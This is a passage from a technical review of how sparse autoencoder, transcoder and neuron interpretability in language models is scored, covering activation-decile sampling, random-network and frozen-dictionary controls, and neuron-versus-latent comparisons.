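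The small gap in the medians hides two larger effects that partly cancel. If $s_d$ is the share of decile $d$'s snippets that the scorer recognises as active, and $c$ is the share of silent snippets that it correctly rejects, the score is

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10} s_d + c\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on top examples were better at rejecting silent snippets and worse at recognising active ones. If such a description raises $c$ by 0.05 but lowers the detection score by 0.02, its accuracy on active snippets must fall by 9 percentage points. Accuracy fell towards the lower deciles for all three sampling methods, and fell fastest for descriptions based on top examples.

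The formula also shows how much testing only on strongly activating snippets can hide a description's failures at weaker activation. If a description fits every snippet in the top three deciles, none in the other seven, and no silent snippets, it scores 1.0 when the activating snippets come only from the top decile and 0.65 when they come from all ten.

Top examples did better on a third measure, the embedding score, which tests whether a description's numerical representation is closer to those of activating snippets than to those of silent ones. This is probably because a short, concrete description resembles the passages it fits more closely than a broad one does. The embedding score seems to track human judgment less well, since its rank correlation with human ratings of descriptions was 0.32, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

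### Two latents that fail in opposite ways

Paulo and colleagues give an example of a latent whose most strongly activating examples led to too narrow a description. From these, the explainer described the latent as responding to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. This description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer described words for separation in space or time, such as "buffers", "zones" and "cushions", and also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series. This description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

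Random silent snippets rarely mention buffers, so a scorer with the narrow description should reject nearly all of them. If $c$ is close to 1, a detection score of 0.74 means that the scorer recognised only about half of the activating snippets. With the broader description, a score of 0.93 means that it recognised at least 86% of them.

The better description also makes the latent look less monosemantic. Buffer zones and a television character have little in common except a string of letters, and the latent may partly be responding to that string. A reader who saw only the top examples would have thought the latent represented a single concept. The second description scores high because it predicts the latent's activity well, but it has to list two unrelated things to do so.

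The explainer did better on the second latent when it was given the strongest snippets. It then described the latent as responding to food and events involving food, often with leftovers, and this description scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When given random snippets, it produced a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance.

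Because the tests cover all ten deciles, a detection score of 0.89 means that the food description fits at least 78% of the latent's activating snippets. The weaker activations were therefore mostly about food too, and the explainer missed the pattern in a random sample. A low score after random sampling can result from the explainer missing a pattern, and a high score on top examples can result from too narrow a test.

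One remedy is to have the explainer write a description from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores better over the whole range. For these two latents, that would give fuzzing scores of 0.95 and 0.89. The chosen description would then need to be scored again on new text, because picking the better of two noisy scores inflates the result.

### The same drop without written descriptions

Even with good sampling, a written description may suit strong activations better because they are easier to put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the description from the test. They trained TopK SAEs on the MLP outputs of four layers of SmolLM2-135M and tested latents as follows:

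1. Pick one of the ten deciles of the latent's activations at random.
2. Take four 32-token snippets from that decile, with the active tokens marked.
3. Add one snippet that activates other latents but not this one, with a similar number of random tokens marked.
4. Ask a person or a language model to pick out the intruder, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, were right 65% of the time across 56 latents and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the intruder, they recognised it in about 56% of all trials and 73% of those from the highest deciles. Each decile had fewer than about 110 human trials, so the standard error for a single decile is roughly 5 percentage points.

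Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the top decile than on the lowest, where it was still clearly above chance. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even at low strengths. The four examples come from the same decile and the judge never sees a written description, so some of the drop doesn't come from the description. Either weak activations have less in common, or judges find it harder to see what they share.

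Paulo and Belrose then tested whether a latent's meaning changes with activation strength. All five snippets now activated the same latent, but one came from a different decile, and Llama 3.1 70B had to find it. If the latent represents an on-or-off property, the model should do no better than chance. If it represents a property with degrees, such as politeness, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and it shouldn't matter which decile supplies the odd one out.

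The results fit neither case well. Llama found a snippet from the lowest decile 51% of the time when the other four came from the highest. When the other four came from a low decile, it essentially never beat chance, and it found a high-decile snippet among them only about 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both binary and monosemantic.

The asymmetry would make sense if strong activations share a clear core and weak ones mix that core with other things. One weak snippet would then stand out among four similar strong ones. A strong snippet among four varied weak ones would look like the most typical example, so the model would tend to pick a weak one instead and do worse than chance, as it did. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but the buffer latent shows a similar pattern.

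Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model that measures whether activating snippets resemble each other. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 for most activation deciles and between 0.64 and 0.70 for the highest. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and it is poor at detecting which tokens are marked. How fast scores fall as activation weakens therefore depends partly on the judge, and a weak judge may find a pattern only among the strongest activations.

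### Transcoder latents hold up better than SAE latents

If weak activations are partly noise from the dictionary, a better dictionary should have less noisy weak activations. Comparing dictionaries trained on MLP layers, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose gave the explainer four snippets from each of ten activation quantiles and tested its descriptions on five others from each. Accuracy fell towards the low quantiles for every kind of dictionary, but more slowly for transcoders and skip transcoders than for SAEs. They take this as a sign that transcoder latents are probably more monosemantic over their whole activation range.

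Five snippets per quantile are weak evidence about one latent, but about 500 latents give roughly 2,500 snippets per quantile, so a visible difference between the curves is unlikely to be chance. The explainer received equal numbers of examples from every quantile, so the SAEs' steeper fall can't come from showing it only top examples. The steeper fall would also fit the argument that an SAE on an MLP's output has to work backwards from a compressed vector, because errors in that process should matter most when the true signal is weak.

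### Neurons match transcoder latents only at the top

Activation strength has a larger effect for neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the sort evaluation on neurons and Gemma Scope transcoder latents from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units and kept only the most active units on each token.

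Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the snippets came from each unit's strongest activations, but their accuracy fell noticeably relative to the latents' when the snippets came from quantiles of the whole activation range. The test uses no written descriptions, so the difference can't come from an explainer's poor descriptions of neurons.

A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose two neurons each respond to ten unrelated topics equally often, but the strongest activations of each concern only one topic. Given top examples, a model can match a new snippet to its neuron almost perfectly. Given five snippets per neuron from the whole range, there is a $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ chance that none of the correct neuron's snippets covers the new snippet's topic. If the model guesses in those cases, its overall accuracy is about 0.70. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar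 structure, in which a neuron's broader activations formed several clusters that each made sense.

The tie at peak activation is weaker evidence than the gap over the whole activation range, because both kinds of unit can do well on an easy test even if one is better. The result also comes from a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through one model. Transcoder latents that closely match a neuron are common at that depth and rare near the input, so in earlier layers, neurons might compare less well with latents.

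The transcoder may also avoid some of the neurons' least coherent activity by not firing. Among latents that closely match a neuron in this layer, the median latent fires about a third as often as its neuron. If raising the neurons' activation threshold had the same effect, some of the transcoder's advantage would come from firing more selectively rather than from finding new directions.

### Scores from top examples alone

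A score on top examples measures whether a unit's strongest activations have a describable pattern, but it is much less informative about what the unit does on a typical token that activates it. This limitation is the main qualification to the results for the best neurons in OpenAI's survey of GPT-2 XL, and it is consistent with the low recall that Huang and colleagues found when they retested those neurons. It is a less likely explanation for the low average over all neurons, since most scored badly even though the test favoured their strongest activations.

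Llama 3.1 8B's neurons did well in Transluce's survey, which focused on their strongest activations, but scored close to chance when Paulo and colleagues tested them over their whole activation range. The sort evaluation on Gemma 3 4B also makes this difference less surprising.

In comparisons between neurons and latents, the bias probably favors neurons. If neurons lose more accuracy than latents at weaker activations, a tie on top examples can hide a real advantage for latents, and such a test probably understates any lead latents have. This reasoning applies only with caution to the top-and-random scores that Huben, Cunningham and colleagues used in the Pythia models, because they compared latents with other directions in the residual stream, not with neurons.

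Top examples are a fair test when only strong activations will be used, for example to flag text on which a unit exceeds a high threshold. A description is then more useful if it comes with the threshold above which it holds. Reporting $s_d$ for each decile alongside the average shows where that threshold lies, and requires no extra computation if the pipeline already samples all ten deciles.

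## Tests against random controls

The studies so far score units from trained language models, so they can't distinguish between two reasons for a high score. A latent may follow something the model learned, or it may follow a regularity in the text itself, such as a common word, which a dictionary could find in almost any network that reads the same text. To separate the two, researchers replace part of the system with random values and score it in the same way. If the random version scores as well as the trained one, a high score is not evidence of learned structure. The trained version may still contain learned structure that the score is too crude to detect.

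Automated interpretability scores depend heavily on whether the transformer or the SAE is random. SAEs trained on random transformers have scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones, while a random SAE on a real transformer scored close to chance.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

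- a re-randomised model, in which every weight matrix holds Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start) and the matching output weights
- the "step-0" model, which is Pythia's published checkpoint from before training began
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random vector every time it occurs, so that no word has a consistent representation

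The SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and had 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream. They were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues report the scores as AUROC, for which chance is again 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and its randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed the same pattern. The randomised versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew.

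With 100 latents per SAE, these comparisons can't resolve small gaps. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents, the standard error of the difference between two SAEs is

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{100}} \approx 0.02$$

so a real advantage of 0.04 for the trained model could go unnoticed in any one layer. An advantage as large as the one that latents usually have over neurons would show up clearly.

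The result doesn't seem to depend much on the SAE training setup. Scores looked similar with a billion training tokens, and with between 16 and 128 latents per dimension. In Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse, yet their explanation scores stayed close to those of the full-sized SAEs. When the training text was cut to a million tokens, however, scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell sharply with depth.

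### Why a random network gives describable latents

The describable latents in randomised transformers probably depend on the network preserving which token it is reading. A randomised transformer still gives each token the same starting vector every time, but the noise control doesn't, and only the noise control scored at chance.

Examples from the untrained Pythia-6.9B fit this. One latent in layer 12 has "trainers" in all of its top examples, which include both tennis coaches and Asics running shoes. Another, in layer 4, fires on "papers", whether the word refers to abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 fires on "Development" in passages about economic development, which suggests that it depends on the preceding word.

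Heap and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that text is already made of many sparse properties, and a random network passes them on. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds the strengths of many properties (mostly near zero), the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

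Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes the directions but not the sparse strengths $z$, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ can be used to look for the same properties as one trained on $x$.

The second mechanism is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on the inputs and outputs of a randomly initialised two-layer MLP. SAEs needed far less activity to reach a given accuracy on inputs built from sparse properties than on Gaussian noise. This difference nearly disappeared on the MLP's outputs, which suggests that a random MLP produces fairly sparse structure whatever it receives. GloVe word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Heap and colleagues found some support for both mechanisms but did not determine which matters more in a full transformer.

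### Where trained and random models differ

Since the random network's latents looked like word detectors, Heap and colleagues measured how far each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_v$ be the share of a latent's summed activation that falls on token $v$, counted over the examples that activate it most. The measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has 0 bits of entropy, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits.

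Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as you would expect if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, because its latents didn't respond consistently to particular words.

High entropy alone is ambiguous, since a latent for eight synonyms and a latent for eight unrelated words can have the same value. In Pythia-6.9B, the explanation scores of individual latents help separate these cases. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower explanation scores. The correlation was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. These latents respond to a variety of words that one description covers, and they are the study's best evidence that training adds something an SAE can find. Average explanation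 scores don't distinguish them from detectors for a single word, which score just as well.

Earlier comparisons had separated trained from random networks more clearly. Bricken and colleagues did so in a one-layer transformer, which agrees with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. The clearest separation in the one-layer transformer came from the test on next-token effects, where the copy with shuffled weights scored at chance. A random network can preserve the identity of the input word, but it has not been trained to promote next tokens that fit the word's meaning. Testing outputs therefore seems better than fuzzing at detecting learned structure, at least in a network small enough for the effects to be easy to calculate.

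Work on chess models found that SAEs recover much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are rare and correspond to particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports second-hand that other researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the result but thought the scoring pipeline explained part of it. Fuzzing could contribute because it builds its wrong answers by marking random other tokens. A description such as "the word papers" makes these very easy to reject, and a latent does not score higher for following something harder.

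Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may well capture more than SAEs on random ones, but that average explanation scores don't show whether they do. They studied one family of models, one text collection and one explainer. In the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they call common SAE metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend using random baselines routinely.

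Latents are still easier to describe than neurons on most tests. But an SAE can apparently produce well-described latents from a network that has learned nothing, so good descriptions alone don't show that latents are the units in which a trained network computes.

### A random dictionary on a trained model

Paulo and colleagues kept the trained language model and scored an SAE whose weights were still at their random starting values. In Gemma 2 9B, that SAE scored only slightly higher than random descriptions do.

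This is consistent with the Pythia results. Training an SAE raised explanation scores by about 0.2, while training the underlying language model raised them little in the larger Pythia models. An SAE learns patterns that recur in its input, and recurring words are present in that input even when the language model is untrained.

An untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat, though. It differs from a trained one in its directions, its thresholds and possibly how often its latents fire, and any of these differences could lower its scores. Controls that freeze one part of the SAE and train the rest are stricter.

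### Freezing half of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this kind of test. They worked on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 latents trained on 500 million tokens. Alongside each ordinary SAE they trained three constrained versions from the same data:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps the decoder directions at random values and trains the rest.
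- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder directions at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

The constraints made the SAEs' reconstructions less accurate. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with JumpReLU and an L0 of 160, the ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen version 79%, the Frozen Decoder 58% and the Frozen Encoder 60%. The Frozen Decoder still uses some information about the data, because the researchers drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations. In the BatchTopK version, this raised its explained variance from 43% to 57%.

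For the explanation scores, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each SAE at an L0 of 160, using up to 15 of the sequences that activated each latent most strongly. A second instance judged 50 sequences that activated the latent to varying degrees and 50 random ones that did not. The BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88, though Korznikov and colleagues give these scores as 0.90 and 0.87 in their abstract.

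The gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could be partly chance. With a standard deviation of 0.12 in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.012, so the gap is about two standard errors. The test was also lenient, because the average latent at that width and L0 fires on about one token in 460, and random inactive sequences are easy to reject for units that fire so rarely. Scores near 0.9 leave little room for a better SAE to score higher, and inactive sequences that are harder to reject might widen the gap.

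The figures in the abstract also come from different controls, and no single control matched the trained SAE on everything. The best control on sparse probing was the Frozen Decoder (0.69 against 0.72 for the trained SAE), and the best on causal editing was the soft-frozen version (0.73 against 0.72).

### How far a soft-frozen decoder can move

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to their starting points. After 10% of the steps, the cosines between the directions and their starting points were still concentrated near 0.8. The researchers therefore proposed that SAEs train "lazily", reducing their error through small adjustments to random directions without learning new ones.

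They support this by calculating the chance that an arbitrary target direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting points. That chance is below 1 in $10^{315}$, so a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't line up with a real property of the model. They conclude that its good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions.

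The calculation is right about complete alignment, but a cosine of 0.8 permits a rotation of 37°, which is a large change. Let $d_0$ be a latent's starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so almost any target is nearly perpendicular to a given starting point. A soft-frozen latent can thus reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours, roughly 29 times the typical value for random directions.

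Several latents can also cover for each other's leftover random parts. If $m$ latents with unrelated starting points all tilt towards $u$ and fire together equally strongly, the cosine between their sum and $u$ is about

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/m}}$$

which is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. An SAE that spends its active latents this way would lose some efficiency but could still represent what the ordinary SAE represents. That would fit the modest drop in explained variance.

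When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit, explained variance fell further, to 73% at a cosine of 0.9 and 69% at 0.95. Sparse probing and causal editing scores changed less, which they take as a sign that those two measures don't depend on learned directions. But at 0.95 a latent can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular target, so latents could still learn a good deal even under the tightest limit. This experiment didn't include explanation scores.

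### The encoder decides when a latent fires

The soft-frozen result has another weakness as evidence about explanation scores. The scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active, which depends directly on the encoder and not on the decoder. Both decoder controls randomise the decoder but leave the encoder free to learn.

The Frozen Encoder is the control that fixes activation patterns at random, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents in the BatchTopK SAE scored above 0.7. Even if all of those had scored 1 and every other latent exactly 0.7, the average would be

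$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

which is still 0.11 below the trained SAE's 0.90. The real gap is almost certainly larger. Explanation scores therefore do distinguish an SAE that learned when to fire from one that didn't.

Even so, 30% of random directions do this well. A random direction with a high threshold fires only on the tokens whose activation vectors are closest to it in direction. Tokens with similar activations often share a word or a topic, so some random directions will fire on sets of tokens that are easy to describe. One of the frozen-encoder latents, for example, had a description about kindness and positive traits in people.

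The share is also close to the one for neurons. When Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 most active neurons on each token in Gemma 2 9B, about a quarter scored above 0.70 on fuzzing. The models and tests differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that a thresholded neuron is about as easy to describe as a thresholded random direction in the residual stream.

| Control | What is random | Control's explanation scores | Scores with the trained version |
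|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B, randomised | The language model | Overlap with the trained model's | AUROC well above chance |
| Heap and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B, noise control | The vector for each token occurrence | Near chance | AUROC well above chance |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | The whole SAE | Median 0.55 on fuzzing | Median 0.76 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, Frozen Encoder | The encoder's directions | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | Mean 0.90 |
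| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, Soft-Frozen Decoder | The decoder's starting directions, which training can rotate by up to 37° | Mean 0.88 | Mean 0.90 |

### Recovering known directions from synthetic data

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so none of these controls can show directly whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0, and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

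When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic version, where directions appeared in anywhere from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000, explained variance rose to 71%. The JumpReLU SAE recovered 225 directions (7%) and the BatchTopK SAE 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data well and still get most of the directions wrong. Theoretical work on dictionary learning had already shown that many different dictionaries can fit the same data.

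The percentages understate how much activity the SAEs captured. Given the spread of frequencies in the test, the most common 7% of directions account for about half of all activations, and the most common 9% for about 60%.

In the latest version of the paper, the failure applies to three of the four designs tested, because TopK SAEs recovered far more. The same was true on SynthSAEBench, a separate synthetic dataset with correlated properties. With K = 20, the average cosine between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's success is an artefact of synthetic data, since on Gemma 2 2B the frozen versions of a TopK SAE were as competitive as those of the other designs. But the frozen controls have the weaknesses already described, so they can't really settle whether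 TopK finds better directions in a real model.

They also argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. In one respect it might be easier. If $k$ random directions of equal strength are active in $n$ dimensions, the reading along an inactive direction has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{k/n}$$

compared with a reading of about 1 along an active one. In the synthetic test this is $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, so around 40 inactive directions would read as strongly as a typical active one, twice the number that are really active. Gemma 2 2B's layer, with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, would have a standard deviation of 0.26. About 5 of the 73,728 directions would then give such false readings, against 160 active ones. Real activations surely aren't built this simply, but the synthetic test has much more interference than the width ratio of 32 suggests. TopK's success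 shows that the problem is solvable, and the failure of the other designs says less about how they behave on real models.

With a real model, researchers can still check whether two SAEs trained from different random starts find the same directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares this agreement with the agreement expected by chance between two random dictionaries. When SAEs were trained with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions stayed within 1.5% of the chance level. This result fits lazy training better than the soft-frozen scores do, but only for SAEs trained with limited compute.

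### What the frozen controls are meant to test

Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their conclusions since the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In the February 2026 preprint, they wrote that SAEs "fail at their core task" and don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the ICML 2026 abstract, they claim only that current metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In the latest version, they describe the work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They add that they didn't test transcoders or crosscoders and don't claim that the gaps would be the same size for them.

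The same version includes significance tests over three training runs for every measure except explanation scores. The ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons. On sparse probing and causal editing, they were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons. Three runs give little power to detect small differences, so the other 19 results don't show that the frozen versions are equally good.

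They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen versions on the same data, use several random seeds, and judge the gap on each measure separately. An SAE that scores 0.90 clearly beats a frozen-encoder version that can average at most 0.79, but barely beats a soft-frozen version that scores 0.88. Adding an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the language model would cover a case the frozen versions miss, in which the SAE has learned a great deal but only about the words in the text.

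## Neurons compared on equal terms with dictionary latents

Random controls test how far a dictionary's explanation scores depend on training, but not whether a model's own neurons would score as well as latents if both were treated the same way. The usual comparison is uneven in at least five ways, each of which probably favours the latents. Latents fire more rarely than neurons, a dictionary has many more units, and many dictionaries read the residual stream. A neuron's positive and negative activations often have unrelated causes but share one description. Pipelines also skip latents that never fire. In one of Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, only 67% of latents fired in a sample of text. If those latents had an average score of 0.78 and the rest counted as 0.5, the whole dictionary would average 0.69.

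The last adjustment is debatable, because someone inspecting the active latents on a token never sees a dead one. The other four apply regardless of how the dictionary is used. Each study below removes some of the five differences, but not all.

### Neurons on a benchmark built for SAEs

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad test of neurons against dictionary latents. In the key-value view of an MLP, each neuron has a key, the input pattern that activates it, and a value, the vector it adds to the output. These correspond to a latent's encoder and decoder directions, so an MLP can be evaluated on SAEBench as if it were a dictionary.

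They tested plain neurons and a thresholded version that keeps only the ten largest activations per token. They also tried multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, so that a neuron with a small activation but a large effect would count for more, but this made almost no difference.

The study covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. The comparison dictionaries are public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, with about 16,000 latents for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons per layer and Llama 14,336, so the SAEs were only about twice as wide as the layers. These are the scores for one middle layer of each model:

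| Measure | Model | SAE | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Untrained MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Gemma 2 2B | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Explanation score | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Sparse probing | Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Sparse probing | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
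| Absorption (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Removing spurious correlations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Removing spurious correlations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Explained variance | Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Explained variance | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |

Thresholding closed about 85% of the gap in explanation scores in both models and left SAEs ahead by 0.01. Transcoder latents in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.790, only slightly higher than the SAE latents.

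Ye and colleagues see no substantial difference between neurons and SAEs, partly because the gaps are small next to the ranges they report, such as ±0.27. They label these ranges as two standard errors of the mean, but they look more like two standard deviations of individual units. If each average covers 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 0.14, the standard error of a difference is

$$0.14 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.006$$

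On that reading, the gap of 0.07 for unthresholded neurons is certainly real, but the gap of 0.01 for thresholded ones could be due to chance. Some of the gain from thresholding may come from SAEBench's scoring method, which can give rarely active units high scores even when their descriptions are poor. With 10 of 9,216 neurons active per token, a scorer that marked every passage inactive would average about 0.70.

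Neurons did better than SAEs on explained variance and absorption. Plain neurons explain all the variance by definition, because the MLP is left in place. Their near-zero absorption is weaker evidence than it seems, since an untrained MLP scores almost as low. Absorption requires a latent that captures most of a concept but misses some cases, so units with no particular relation to the concept can't show it.

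Thresholding has drawbacks that explanation scores don't measure. The ten strongest neurons per token explain only 16% of the variance in Gemma and 24% in Llama, and they scored below an untrained MLP on sparse probing. When Ye and colleagues kept more neurons per token, sparse probing improved but explanation scores fell. Neurons therefore nearly match SAEs in explanation scores when thresholded and at identifying labelled concepts when not, but neither version does both.

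SAEs clearly outperformed neurons at removing spurious correlations that a classifier has learned, such as one between gender and profession. Ye and colleagues found this measure highly unstable and treated it as supplementary. Another test in SAEBench edits one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a country, and checks whether the edit works and leaves the other attributes alone. Every method scored above 0.93 on leaving the others alone and about 0.01 or less on making the edit. An edit that did nothing would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so we can learn little about either kind of unit from these results.

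### Reading the units by hand

One of the researchers also judged 50 plain neurons, 50 thresholded neurons, 50 SAE latents and 50 transcoder latents from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, in random order and without seeing which type each one was. Each was shown with the ten texts that activated it most strongly. The researcher found a clear pattern in 14 of the plain neurons, 18 of the thresholded neurons, 15 of the SAE latents and 27 of the transcoder latents.

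With groups of 50, the standard error of the difference between two of these shares is nearly 10 percentage points. The SAE and the neurons are therefore indistinguishable here, but the transcoder's lead over plain neurons, 54% against 28%, is probably real. Ye and colleagues put more weight on the number of units that respond to a concept rather than only to a particular word or symbol. Those counts ranged from 8 to 11, and most of the transcoder's extra patterns were superficial.

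The annotator also guessed which of the four sources each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of plain neurons, because their activations tended to be small and variable, so the ratings of these neurons were not really blind. For the other three sources, accuracy was between 13% and 28%, roughly chance. Using only the texts that activated each unit most strongly should also have helped the neurons, whose weaker activations are harder to interpret than those of transcoder latents.

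The researchers then compared the output vector of every neuron with the decoder direction of every transcoder latent in the same layer. They found that 527 neurons (5.7%) had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with at least one latent, while 41% of neurons had no similarity above 0.3 with any latent. Among the latents, 66% had no similarity above 0.3 with any neuron.

A second member of the team examined samples from each group. A clear pattern was visible in 23 of 50 matched pairs but 9 of 50 neurons without a counterpart, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Among latents without a counterpart, 20 of 43 showed a clear pattern (the paper implies a sample of 50, but its counts add up to 43). The transcoder seems to have kept the neurons that were easiest to interpret and replaced many of the others with units about as easy to interpret as the ones it kept. Ye and colleagues can't tell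 whether the replacements are simpler parts of what the neurons compute or artifacts of the transcoder.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons and latents by how few of each are needed to account for a behaviour. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are sets of units that reproduce a behaviour when every other unit is held at its average. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents".

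Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline by treating the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons. Each coordinate is a weighted mixture of all the neurons, with no nonlinear function of its own. Circuits built from the actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output coordinates. A better method of estimating each unit's effect on the output closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect results.

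The benchmark even allowed an SAE circuit to include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit, which helps SAEs. But subject–verb agreement in short template sentences is a simple behaviour, and a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons. The result shows that neurons can explain one behaviour efficiently, but not that they are easy to describe in general.

### Two units in every neuron

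In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski address the sign problem by splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative unit, and they derive the direction each unit responds to.

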